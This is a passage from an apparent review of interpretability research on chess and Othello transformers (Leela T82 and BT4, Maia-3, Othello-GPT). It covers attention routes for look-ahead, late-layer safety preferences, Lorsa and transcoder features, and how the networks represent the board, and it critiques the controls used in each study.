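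It also cannot show that the network has worked out the win. Leela's separate output for the game's result gives an average winning probability of 21.6% in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the right move is played, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. Sandmann and colleagues write that the model "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". Their tests support the weaker claim that information favouring the solution is present and has some influence, but that other considerations outweigh it.

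#### Does the route ever change which move leads?

To test whether cutting the same L12H12 entry changes which move ranks first, and not only the moves' probabilities, the researchers read the move after layer 13, the penultimate layer. They used the 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicates look-ahead and the right move ranks first at that layer without the cut. The cut removes the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles.

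| Entries set to zero | Right move loses first place | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd-to-1st entry in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Most-attended other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 3rd-to-1st entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Most-attended other entry in each of these two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

In the original study, the critical entry was often the largest in its head, but the study did not compare it with the most-attended other entry. Here, removing that other entry has much less effect than removing the critical one.

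The right move often leads only narrowly after layer 13, with a median probability of 39%, which helps explain why the controls sometimes displace it too. The larger effect of cutting both heads suggests that L13H3 partly backs up L12H12. Without the requirement that patching indicate look-ahead, 3,781 puzzles qualify, and cutting both entries displaces the right move in 32.2% of them, against 8.4% for the control.

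Sandmann and colleagues regard these percentages as lower bounds on how often the intermediate solution requires look-ahead, since the information can also take other paths. This is reasonable only for the readout after layer 13. In all these puzzles T82 ends up playing a move other than that solution, so the test does not measure how often the route determines its final move.

#### The other heads and the probe

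Across the forgotten puzzles, the entries in L12H17 and L13H3 that link the 3rd move to the 1st follow the same pattern as in L12H12, with outsized effects for a single entry. L11H10 and L11H13 show no visible effect, which agrees with the results for these two heads in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

The bilinear probe finds the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90% in solved ones. For the forgotten puzzles, the researchers had to supply the target square of the right first move, because the network does not choose that move. Probes on a network with random weights also do worse on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves. The gap does not necessarily mean that T82 represents the 3rd move less clearly when it plays a different move.

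### The last feed-forward step

When Sandmann and colleagues read the move between the attention and feed-forward steps of the last layer, the network still solves 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the final feed-forward step then ranks another move above the right one. On ordinary positions from computer games, this step produces a far larger output than the feed-forward steps in earlier layers.

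The feed-forward part treats each square separately, so anything it uses to favour another move must already be in the vectors at the individual squares. In the example, L12H12 can deliver information to f1 in layer 12 and raise the score of the capture, but the capture can still lose because of what the feed-forward part computes. A researcher who traced only the attention route could find it working in both solved and forgotten puzzles, and so could not use it to predict which move the network plays.

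### A preference for safe play

In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safety, and measured this with the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. These terms give scores for such things as king safety and threats. For each legal move m, the researchers computed the change Δc(m) in one term and averaged the changes using the readout's move probabilities π(m):

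Δc = Σ π(m) Δc(m)

If a readout gives 75% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 25% to one that worsens it by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20 = 10. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favour attacking moves. The later layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

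The researchers then tried to weaken this preference by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations. They calculated which direction in the residual stream most changes the final preference for reducing the opponent's threats. After layer 13, they shifted the activation at every square in the opposite direction, by half the average length of an activation. They chose this setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With this steering, the network solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, after they removed overlaps between the two sets.

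This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the problem, but steering does more than undo a late override. On the general set, it also solves 34.4% of the puzzles in which the right move did not lead at any layer. Across the whole set, it gains 519 solutions and loses 129, which raises the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Because the right answers are so often forcing moves, any push towards captures and checks might help.

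Sandmann and colleagues found that this explanation accounts for only part of the effect. Stockfish terms that distinguish forcing moves from other moves tend to work better for steering. But three of the four safety-related terms work better than this tendency predicts, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, works only slightly better. Random directions do not produce comparable gains. The researchers call safety preferences a primary cause of forgotten puzzles, but say they do not know exactly how the network implements them.

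Training on the forgotten puzzles would have favoured the solution over the safe moves, but these positions probably never came up. T82 learned to match the results of a search, so the researchers ran that search on the puzzles with the original training settings. On average, the resulting target puts 93.1% of its weight on the right move, and the right move ranks first in 99.4% of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues infer that the network learned a preference that is sensible in typical positions and also applies it where it does harm. The tournament results fit this view, since the last layer adds about 600 Elo points overall.

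The full engine can recover from the override by searching. In forgotten puzzles, it needs more search when it starts from the last layer's probabilities than when it starts from layer 13's. But starting from the last layer's probabilities helps in solved puzzles.

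## Single features traced between squares in newer chess networks

The tests on T82 patch a whole head or, at their finest, cut a single attention entry and everything that passes through it. Each head writes 32 numbers to every square, which is enough to carry several unrelated signals, and testing them together can mislead. In *Fork around and find out part 3*, removing the knight-shaped head from the smallest Maia-3 network lowers the logit of good knight moves that create a threat by 0.67 on average and raises the logit of pointless knight moves by slightly more. An average over all knight moves could be near zero, which would make the head look unimportant.

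A network can also spread one signal over many heads, which may be why patching single heads in T82 had no strong effect in puzzle sets 122 and 123. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) call both problems "attention superposition" in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They point to a constructed example in which two heads carry out five separate functions between them.

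### Splitting attention into one-dimensional units

He et al. propose Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which trains a substitute for one layer's attention. The substitute receives the same input and learns to reproduce the same output. It consists of thousands of small units. Each unit takes in a single number from every token position and writes along one fixed direction, and only the few dozen most active units can write at each position.

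He and colleagues first tried Lorsa on language models. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in each layer. They then counted how many original heads are needed to account for 90% of each unit's output. About half the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (They write in the main text that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which does not match this count.) If chess networks are similar, single-head experiments would often catch only part of a signal.

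Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied the method to Leela's BT4, which has 15 layers with 32 heads each and a vector of 1,024 numbers per square. They trained 16,384 Lorsa units for the attention of each layer, and a transcoder with 16,384 features for each feed-forward part. Both allow 30 to be active on a square. The transcoder computes

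z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

where x is the vector that enters the feed-forward part at one square. W_E and b_E give every feature a score, and TopK keeps the 30 highest and sets the others to zero. Each remaining feature then adds its own fixed direction, a column of W_D, to the output ŷ, in proportion to its score. One such feature in the first layer is active exactly on the squares of the opponent's knights.

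A transcoder works on each square separately, like the feed-forward layers, so it cannot show how information reaches a square. Monroe and colleagues trained one on Maia-3 and found many features that are most active on the squares involved in a fork or a pin. They did not decompose the attention, so their results do not show how information about the tactic reaches those squares.

Lorsa units do carry information between squares, and their simple form makes it possible to say how much each square contributes. For a given unit, the contribution of square j to the activation at square i is

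c_ij = A_ij (w_Vᵀ x_j)

Here A_ij is the unit's attention weight from square i to square j, and w_V is the vector that extracts a single number from x_j. The activation z_i is the sum of c_ij over all 64 squares j, and the unit writes z_i times its output direction to square i.

The invented example with squares A, B and C already had this form, since its values were single numbers. A's attention weights on the three squares were 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107, and their values were 1, 10 and 0, so the contributions to A were 0.107, 7.87 and 0. A gives itself and C the same weight, but C contributes nothing. An attention pattern cannot show this difference because it leaves out the values.

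However, a link between two squares in a Lorsa unit is part of the substitute, and it need not match a link in any of BT4's heads. He and colleagues found that their units fit worse if they had to keep the original heads' query and key matrices. Groups of units also share queries and keys, so a unit is one-dimensional only in what it reads and writes. Lin and colleagues report that the substitutes explain more than 60% of the variance in every layer, and the least for attention in the middle layers. In the worst layers, more than a third of the variance could therefore come from computation that no unit captures.

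### A bishop's control of h7

Lin and colleagues' main example is a position in which White can checkmate in one move by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, which is protected there by a bishop on d3. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search, but here it assigns the mate a probability of only 28.75%. It assigns 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

Three Lorsa units, in layers 1, 7 and 8, are active on h7 and receive large contributions from d3. Lin and colleagues checked two of them against the rule that the unit should be active on squares the player's own bishop can reach. The rule held for 86.3% of the layer 7 unit's sampled activations and 98.7% of the layer 8 unit's.

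To test the route, they set the entry for h7 reading d3 to zero in all three units. The units' activations at h7 fell sharply, but the probability of the mate only dropped to 23.35%. This is a small effect for information that decides whether the move works, since the king could take the queen without the bishop there.

They then tried a stronger intervention, called steering, which changes the residual stream h to

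h̃ = h + α a W

where a is the unit's activation, W is its output direction and α is the steering factor. With α = −1, this removes what the unit wrote. With α = −2, it also writes the same amount in the opposite direction. Steering the three bishop units with α = −2 reduced the probability of the mate to 0.7%.

| Intervention | Probability of the mate | Log-odds reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.75% | – |
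| Cut the d3-to-h7 entries in three units | 23.35% | 0.28 |
| Copy the "covered by a rook" signal to h7 | 9.32% | 1.37 |
| Steer the three units with α = −2 | 0.7% | 4.05 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between 23.35% and 0.7% to redundancy. The three units have very similar output directions, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. If other units also write "a bishop covers this square" along roughly this direction, removing these three leaves much of the signal in place, while a strong push in the opposite direction also cancels what the other units contribute.

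This explanation is plausible and fits the small effect of the cut, but the gap also reflects the strength of the steering. Subtracting a signal twice does more than remove it, and may leave h7 with a vector that no real position would produce. The cut also affects only what comes from d3, while steering acts on the units' whole activation. If steering had simply doubled the effect of the cut, the mate would have kept a probability of about 18%. Lin and colleagues give no result for these three units at α = −1, or for an equally large push in an unrelated direction, so we cannot tell how much of the collapse is due to redundancy. The figure of 23.35% is the better measure of what passes from d3 to h7 through these three units.

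#### Writing a false fact

In the same position, Black has a rook on f7, which would guard h7 if Black's knight on g7 were not in the way. A Lorsa unit in layer 0 marks the squares that an opposing rook covers along its rank, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook's cover extended one square further. The probability of the mate fell to 9.32%, and several later features at h7 that were connected with the queen's attack dropped to zero.

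Jenner and colleagues had tried to edit T82 along the direction their probe found, but random changes did about as much damage. Here, the edit has a definite meaning in chess, and the network's preference changes accordingly. Copying an unrelated signal to h7 would have been a useful control, because any strong enough disturbance of that square might lower the move's probability.

The explanation for why BT4 prefers another move is less secure. Removing White's pawn on g2 raises the mate to 91.7%, and zeroing the transcoder feature that marks this pawn raises it to 90.6%, so the feature accounts for nearly all of the pawn's influence. Lin and colleagues think that the pawn, which protects White's queen on h3, makes the position look stable and biases BT4 towards a cautious move. Their tests of this idea show much smaller effects. For example, suppressing a feature for queen exchanges on h3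 adds only 3.62 percentage points to the mate.

None of these experiments shows information flowing backward or forward between moves. The bishop already stands on d3, and the line ends after one move, so no information can come from a later move. Much like T82's piece-movement heads, the three units carry a piece's influence to the squares it can reach.

### A backward path in BT4

An appendix case does involve a later move. It has the same moves as the running example: White sacrifices a knight on g6, and a rook then mates on h4. To trace the computation behind a move, Lin and colleagues build what they call a reasoning pathway from Lorsa units and transcoder features, which they refer to collectively as features. They proceed as follows:

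1. They remove each active feature in turn (α = −1) and record how much the probability of the move changes.
2. They keep the features with the largest effects, 200 in the main example.
3. They remove each of these and measure the relative change in the activations of those in later layers.
4. They draw a link wherever this change exceeds 10%.

In the pathway for the knight move, features on g6 represent that Black's h7 pawn defends that square. A group of rook-attack features is active on h4, where the mating move would land. Lorsa units, including one in layer 14, then carry information from h4 back to g6, where it can affect the knight move's score.

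Information flows in the same direction here as Jenner and colleagues found in L12H12, but in a different Leela network. This result is also more specific about what each square holds, since the features at h4 respond to rook attacks in other positions too. However, Lin and colleagues report no numbers for the case. A unit has to affect the move's probability to enter the pathway, but they do not say by how much, and they describe no test that cuts only the link from h4 to g6. One position, apparently chosen because earlier work had discussed it, does not show how often BT4 uses such a route.

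The route also comes late in BT4. Its layers are numbered from zero, so layer 14 is the last, and only that layer's feed-forward part and the output networks can still use the unit's output. In T82, two more layers follow L12H12, and other squares could receive the information from g6 in those layers.

In a second case from the appendix, Black's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to defend the square. A unit in layer 13 carries to h7 the information that the knight can defend it, and a unit in layer 14 carries information from h7 back to the square the knight moves to. The later move here is the opponent's, and the knight move prevents it. Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the opponent's reply, but their puzzles were about attacks, and they tested the reply that follows in the principal variation, so they would have missed a threat that never appears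 in that line. Again, Lin and colleagues illustrate the route but do not measure the effect of cutting it.

### How much two candidate moves share

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of BT4's two most probable moves in many positions. For each move, they took the 100 most influential features and divided the number that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either:

overlap = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

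The result is lower than the fraction of either move's features that the other move shares, because the denominator includes the unshared features of both. If two sets of 100 features have an overlap of 7.05%, they share about 13 of roughly 187 distinct features.

| Positions | Mean overlap | Approximate number shared out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Top move at least 80 points ahead | 1.63% | 3 |
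| Top two moves within 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The two moves share far more features than chance would give, but most of the features that matter for one are not among the most important for the other. The overlap is higher for moves from the same source square, as expected, since BT4 scores a move from the final vectors of its source and target squares. Lin and colleagues found that the influential features gather on these two squares in the later layers, and by layer 14 nearly all of the measured effect comes from them. Two moves with different squares will therefore share few late features, even if they share much of the earlier computation. The implications for reuse depend on which features the moves share and in which layers, which an average overlap does not show.

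Lin and colleagues also measure how much removing one feature changes a later one. Cohesion is the average relative change when both features are in the same pathway, and coupling is the average when they are in different pathways. In positions where the top move leads by at least 80 points, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%. Removing a feature that supports the top move therefore tends to change that move's later features a lot and the rival move's very little.

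These positions are extreme, though, because if one move leads by 80 percentage points, the other can have a probability of at most 10%. Lin and colleagues prefer to analyse moves above 25%, because small probabilities make the effects noisy. The sharpest separation therefore comes from comparing a clear favourite with a very unlikely move. Cohesion is still higher than coupling in their other groups of positions, including those where both moves start from the same square.

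### Higher skill settings and deeper heads

Maia-3 makes a different kind of comparison possible, because it takes the players' ratings as an input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, varied this input from Elo 700 to 2500 and left every weight in the network unchanged. For a rating k, the network receives a mixture of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play:

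e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000

Going from 700 to 2500 lowers the share of the weak vector from 86% to 50%.

The study uses the 23-million-parameter version, which has 8 layers with 16 heads each. At each of 19 ratings, Litman removed the 128 heads one at a time and recorded how much the logit of a chosen move changed. The layers' average depth, weighted by the size of these changes, is

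centre = Σ ℓ m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ

where m_ℓ is the total absolute change from removing the heads of layer ℓ. If layers 2 and 6 each accounted for half the total, the centre would be 4.

Litman began with moves that fork the king and queen, using 500 positions for each of four piece types. The table covers only the positions where the fork is the network's top choice at every rating, so changes in its preferred move cannot explain the result.

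| Forking piece | Positions | Shift from Elo 700 to 2500, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | +0.52 |
| Bishop | 243 | +0.55 |
| Knight | 368 | +0.88 |
| Rook | 238 | +0.52 |

The centre moves deeper at each of the 18 steps for every piece. Most of the change comes at low ratings, and nearly two thirds of the shift for knight forks occurs between 700 and 1200.

To test whether the shift only reflects growing confidence in a strong move, Litman measured the blunders that the network rates most probable in the same positions, where a blunder is a move that leaves a piece free to be taken. These blunders become less probable as the rating rises, but their centres still move 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. In another check, without ablation, Litman read the move from each layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did in T82, and found that the fork reaches 75% of its final logit later in the network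 at higher ratings.

One head in layer 2 has a roughly constant effect on forks at all ratings, so the shift does not come from moving the whole computation to new heads. Two deeper heads, L5H2 and L7H12, become four to eight times as important for knight forks as the rating rises, and account for 30% of the total effect at a rating of 2500.

The puzzle results do not support the idea that the extra depth is longer look-ahead. Litman compared the shift for each puzzle's solution with the shift for the network's best other move in the same position. The difference is 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping confidence intervals. For sacrifices, which made up much of the evidence in T82, the difference is indistinguishable from zero. Knight forks, whose benefit is visible right after the move, have the largest difference, at 0.51 layers.

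The study does not test the direction of flow. "Deeper" refers to the order of the layers, not of the moves in a line. Removing a whole head also removes all its links between squares at once, and the absolute changes do not distinguish a head that supports the move from one that suppresses it.

Litman shows attention maps for the three heads on one position from a game the network played against itself. In L5H2, the square of a valuable piece seems to attend most to a square from which a knight could fork it, which would move information from the knight's possible landing square to the piece under attack. In the knight-shaped head of the smallest Maia-3, the landing square attended to the king and queen, so information moved the opposite way. The two networks may well compute forks differently, or each may use both directions in different heads. Cutting the attention entries in L5H2 one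 at a time, as Jenner and colleagues did in L12H12, would show whether computing the fork depends on the most prominent link in the map.

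## Othello-GPT and the heads that sort past moves by player

Othello-GPT's causal mask lets information pass only from earlier moves to later ones, so researchers did not have to find the direction of flow, as they did for squares in the chess networks. A head's attention pattern can show which earlier moves it selects, and many heads select one player's moves.

### Whose disc is it?

Li and colleagues could read the colours of the discs with probes that had a hidden layer, but not with linear ones. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes work well on the same network if they classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Probes for black, white and empty reached about 75% accuracy at best. Probes for "mine", "yours" and empty reached 90.9%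 after the first layer and 99.6% after the seventh.

This makes sense because the network predicts a move for White at one token and for Black at the next, under the same rules. A disc that isn't flipped therefore changes its label every turn. Recent work, such as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), uses the same kind of labels.

Some papers use "mine" to refer to the player about to move, and others use it to refer to the player who has just moved. To avoid confusion, "the mover" here means the player who made the move at the current token, and "the opponent" means the other player, who normally moves next.

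### Four kinds of head

Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to every other move. They list two first-layer heads that attend to "my" moves and three that attend to "your" moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) sorted all 64 heads roughly into four types by their attention patterns on a sample game. The table gives the percentage of heads of each type in each layer, where one head is 12.5%.

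| Layer | Opponent's moves ("mine") | Mover's moves ("theirs") | Last move | First move | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 49.9% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% | 12.6% |
| 7 | 10.2% | 11.5% | 0% | 28.8% | 49.5% |
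| 8 | 0.2% | 26.5% | 23.4% | 25.8% | 24.2% |

These figures are approximate. According to the paper's text, the first four layers contain only player-sorting heads, which does not match the first two rows of the table. One of the paper's examples of a first-move head is in layer 6, where the table shows almost none. The main trend is still clear, with player-sorting heads dominating the first six layers and becoming less common in the last two.

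The two studies may not be independent. Nanda and colleagues list heads 1, 3 and 8 of the first layer as attending to "your" moves and heads 4 and 7 as attending to "my" moves. Hazineh and colleagues give head 1 as an example of a "mine" head and head 4 as an example of a "theirs" head, and their first layer also has three heads of one kind and two of the other. Their probe accuracies are within about 0.1 percentage points of Nanda and colleagues' in every layer. Hazineh and colleagues write that they trained the network themselves, but the two papers could well describe the same heads under opposite labels.

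The player-sorting heads in early layers read from the whole game so far, while those in later layers read only from the nearest moves of the player they follow.

Hazineh and colleagues found player-sorting heads even in a single-layer network. A head in that network receives only each move and when it was played, because no earlier layer has computed anything else. The alternating pattern is therefore not evidence that a head retrieves a stored board. Linear probes can recover much of the board from this network, but editing the board the probes recover does not change the predicted moves as expected.

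First-move heads may not use any information about the first move. Attention weights add up to one, so a head must attend to some token even when none is relevant. *Othello GPT* (2025) describes such a case in a network trained on a six-by-six board. One head in the third layer attends to the token for the move to D5 if a player has placed a disc there, and defaults to the first token otherwise. Its output marks D5 as occupied in the first case and empty in the second. The post bases this account on the head's weights and attention patterns and does not report removing the head. It also does not explain why the network needs this head, given that the first layer already computes which squares are empty.

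### Two successive turns in a short game

A made-up Othello game illustrates what the player-sorting heads read. Rows are lettered and columns are numbered. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White starts with discs on D5 and E4.

| Token | Player | Places a disc on | Flips | C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | C5 | D5 | Empty |
| 2 | White | C4 | D4 | White |
| 3 | Black | C3 | C4, D4 | Black |
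| 4 | White | B4 | C4, D4 | White |

At token 3, Black is the mover, so a head that tracks the mover's moves attends to C5 and C3, and a head that tracks the opponent's moves attends to C4. At token 4, White is the mover, so the first head switches to White's moves, C4 and B4, and the second switches to Black's, C5 and C3.

This identifies the player who placed each disc, but that player may not own it now. At token 3, the opponent-following head attends to White's move on C4, but Black has just captured that disc. The four starting discs have no tokens. To get the colours right, the network also has to compute which discs each move flips.

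#### When a player passes

A player with no legal move must pass, but the vocabulary of Li and colleagues has no token for a pass, so the next token is another move by the opponent. If White had to pass after token 3, for example, token 4 would be Black's, but a head that attends to every other token would assign it to White.

Heads in the first layer can hardly avoid this mistake, because they have access only to each move's identity and its place in the sequence, and detecting a pass generally requires knowing the board. Later layers could correct the error once more of the position has been computed. None of these studies reports how the heads behave after a pass, although such games would be a good test of whether a head sorts moves by player or just by alternating turns. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, account for skipped turns when they define an out-of-turn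 move, but they study how activations reflect broken rules and do not examine the heads.

### How a head tells the players apart

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced one alternating pattern to its inputs. They trained a smaller Othello-GPT with 6 layers and 128 numbers per token. They used sparse dictionary learning to describe each network component's output as a sum of features, each with a strength c and a fixed direction d.

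Because a match score is linear in the query's vector and in the key's vector, it splits into contributions from pairs of features. Apart from scaling, the score for token i reading token j is approximately

Σₖ Σₗ (cₖ dₖ) W_Q W_Kᵀ (cₗ dₗ)ᵀ

where k runs over the features at token i and l over those at token j. A large term means that the head responds to that particular combination.

He and colleagues applied this to a second-layer head that attends to the opponent's moves, examining the score for attention from token 14 to token 13. The largest contributions at token 13 come from the position embedding, a learned vector for the token's place in the sequence, and from two features that indicate a move by White. At token 14, they come from the position embedding and a feature that indicates a move by Black. The head gives a high score when the two tokens indicate different players, which produces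 the alternating pattern.

In a game without passes, however, a feature for "White's move" is active at the same tokens as one for "every second token", so the analysis does not show whether the network tracks the player separately from the position. It also explains each score separately, not how the softmax weighs the scores against each other. He and colleagues present the method as an alternative to patching, and they did not remove these features to check whether the head stops sorting the moves.

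### How the network represents captured discs

The same study shows how the network can detect a capture. In its example, White plays on d2 at move 6, Black on c3 at move 7, and White on b4 at move 8. The three squares lie on a diagonal, so White's last move captures the disc on c3.

At the token for move 8, three features in the first layer's attention output bring together the pieces played at moves 6, 7 and 8. The heads also supply which player made each move. The feed-forward part of the second layer then acts as an "and" gate, writing that c3 now belongs to White if all three features are present.

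Token 3 of the invented game has the same structure. Black played C5, White played C4 and Black played C3, which is enough to infer that Black has captured C4. The inference can fail because it relies on who placed the discs, and a disc can be flipped later. If Black's move 7 had flipped D2, White's move 8 would not have captured C3 along this diagonal.

To find the gate's inputs, He and colleagues held the nonlinear part of the feed-forward step fixed and treated the rest as linear. For each of 180 features, they compared the five most important inputs found by this approximation with the five found by patching. The average overlap, calculated as shared inputs divided by distinct inputs across both lists, was 0.68, or about four shared inputs out of five. The approximation misses inputs that work by switching off an opposing signal, so the example may leave out part of the computation.

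Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents captures much more generally. They trained linear probes to detect which discs the current move flips. The F1 score, which combines the share of flips a probe finds with the share of its predicted flips that are correct, rises from 74.8 after the first layer to 97.1 after the sixth. They also subtracted the "flipped" direction for one captured disc and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal if that disc had kept its old colour. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 without the edit to 0.49 with it.

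This is causal evidence, but it may not isolate the capture. A flipped disc always ends up in the mover's colour, so the "flipped" direction could overlap with the direction for that colour, and subtracting it could change the colour directly. To control for this, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* makes its "flipped" direction orthogonal to the "yours" direction, a step that Nanda and colleagues do not report.

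### Why the network cannot update the board one move at a time

A person following a game record would keep one board and update it after every move:

boardₜ = f(boardₜ₋₁, moveₜ)

Othello-GPT cannot do this over a whole game. Suppose the board at token t − 1 is complete after layer n. Token t can first read it in layer n + 1, so its own board cannot be complete before then. If Lₜ is the layer in which the board at token t is complete, this gives

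Lₜ ≥ Lₜ₋₁ + 1

and therefore Lₜ ≥ L₁ + t − 1. Even if the first board is complete after one layer, the eighth needs all eight layers, and the board after 60 moves needs 60. Nanda and colleagues make this point in a footnote. *Othello GPT* calculates that its smaller board would require 31 layers, although its probes suggest that about five are enough. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes the same limitation for transformers in general: the representation of a changing state moves up through the layers with each step.

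If Othello-GPT updated its board one move at a time, it would run out of layers after about eight moves, but the probes reach more than 99% accuracy on whole games. It must therefore work on many tokens in parallel. A reader's comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, adds that if every token completes its board in the same layer, no token can use another's finished board in time to compute its own.

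The argument rules out only a chain in which each token gets a finished board from the token before it. A token could still get a partly computed board, which might be nearly correct. In principle, a network could also combine the effects of moves in pairs, then in groups of four, eight and so on, covering 60 moves in six rounds. But each group would have to encode how its moves change any possible starting board, and these studies do not describe such a mechanism.

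### What the network rebuilds and what it carries forward

The network seems to recompute which squares are empty at every token. A square is empty if no player has placed a disc there, so the network only has to check the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues calculated what the first layer's heads write when they read a move, and compared it with their probe's direction for "empty" on that square. The average cosine similarity was −0.86, so the heads write almost the opposite of "empty". The probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% after it. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* also finds that some first-layer heads pass on which squares the players have just used.

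Colours are harder, because they depend on the captures. Here, the network does seem to reuse some earlier work. In the example from He and colleagues, a feature at move 8 represents the colours of six tiles around d3, and it receives information from three tokens:

- From move 6, one head brings the information that d2 is white.
- From move 7, another head brings the information that c2, d3 and e4 are black.
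- At move 8 itself, the first head copies the information that c3 and d4 are white.

The third layer combines these fragments, which the second layer computed. The black discs belong to the mover at move 7 and to the opponent at move 8, so the head also has to swap the labels. In each case, one head accounts for nearly all of the relevant transfer.

This example falls between rebuilding the board from the list of moves and carrying a finished board forward. But it covers only one feature in one position, and the three contributions make up a small part of that feature's activation. According to He and colleagues, most of the rest comes from redundant features with similar meanings. They also suggest that heads may copy outdated colours from earlier tokens, and that information about later captures usually cancels them.

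Probes for the previous board work almost as well as probes for the current board in *Othello GPT*, but this does not show that a head has copied the previous colours from the previous token. *Othello GPT* notes that the current colours equal the previous ones plus the captures. If a token represents the current board and the latest captures, a linear probe can recover the previous colours by subtraction.

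Editing experiments are also ambiguous. When Li and colleagues edited the representation of the board at the latest token, later layers partly undid the change, so the researchers repeated the edit in each layer. They explain that later layers draw on earlier board representations that the edit has not touched. Heads may keep copying pieces of board information from previous tokens, but the latest token's own vector may also contain traces of the original board. Blocking attention to earlier tokens after the edit could separate these explanations.

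#### Many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* proposes that the network computes the board with many independent rules that each cover a small area. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, details one of these rules. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. The same rule moved down one row would give the right result at token 4 of the invented game, where White plays B4 and ends up with C4, D4 and E4.

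The A4 rule does not check the colours of the discs in between, so it also fires when there is no capture. When this happens, the network usually still reaches the correct colours, but in a later layer. The report also shows the probed colours of individual squares fluctuating from layer to layer, as one would expect if many unreliable rules contribute.

This approach suits the depth limit because the network can apply rough rules at all tokens at once, without waiting for a finished board. But the evidence for it is uneven. The report's most systematic results concern the next step, from the board to the legal moves. It identifies 610 neurons that each detect a set of board patterns that make one move legal. Its evidence on how the network computes the board itself is limited to one detailed rule and the fluctuating probabilities, and it does not rule out that the network also learned a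 single compact algorithm. Another comment on the report points out that even a simple algorithm can look like many unrelated local checks when a network runs it in parallel.

The network becomes less accurate late in the game. Cao and colleagues find that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% at move 58. Nanda and colleagues report that board accuracy also falls near the end, and that from about move 30, the network sometimes identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than it identifies the complete board. The decline could come from errors that accumulate from token to token, or from local rules that fail more often on a crowded board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may also depend less on the full board late in the game, because it can identify the legal moves from simpler clues.

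#### Does training prepare tokens for later readers?

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) address the question by studying training in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. At any point in a game, the colours of some tiles don't affect which moves are legal next, so the network could ignore them when predicting the next move. But these colours may matter later, and if the network represents them anyway, this may be because computations at later tokens use them.

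To test this, Rofin and colleagues divided the training signal for each token's features into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next move at that token. The "pre-cached" part comes from predictions at later tokens that read from that token. The shared part arises because all tokens use the same weights, so what the network learns at one token also affects the others. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part helped form the network's representation of the tiles.

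| Training signal | Tiles that affect the next legal moves | Tiles that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

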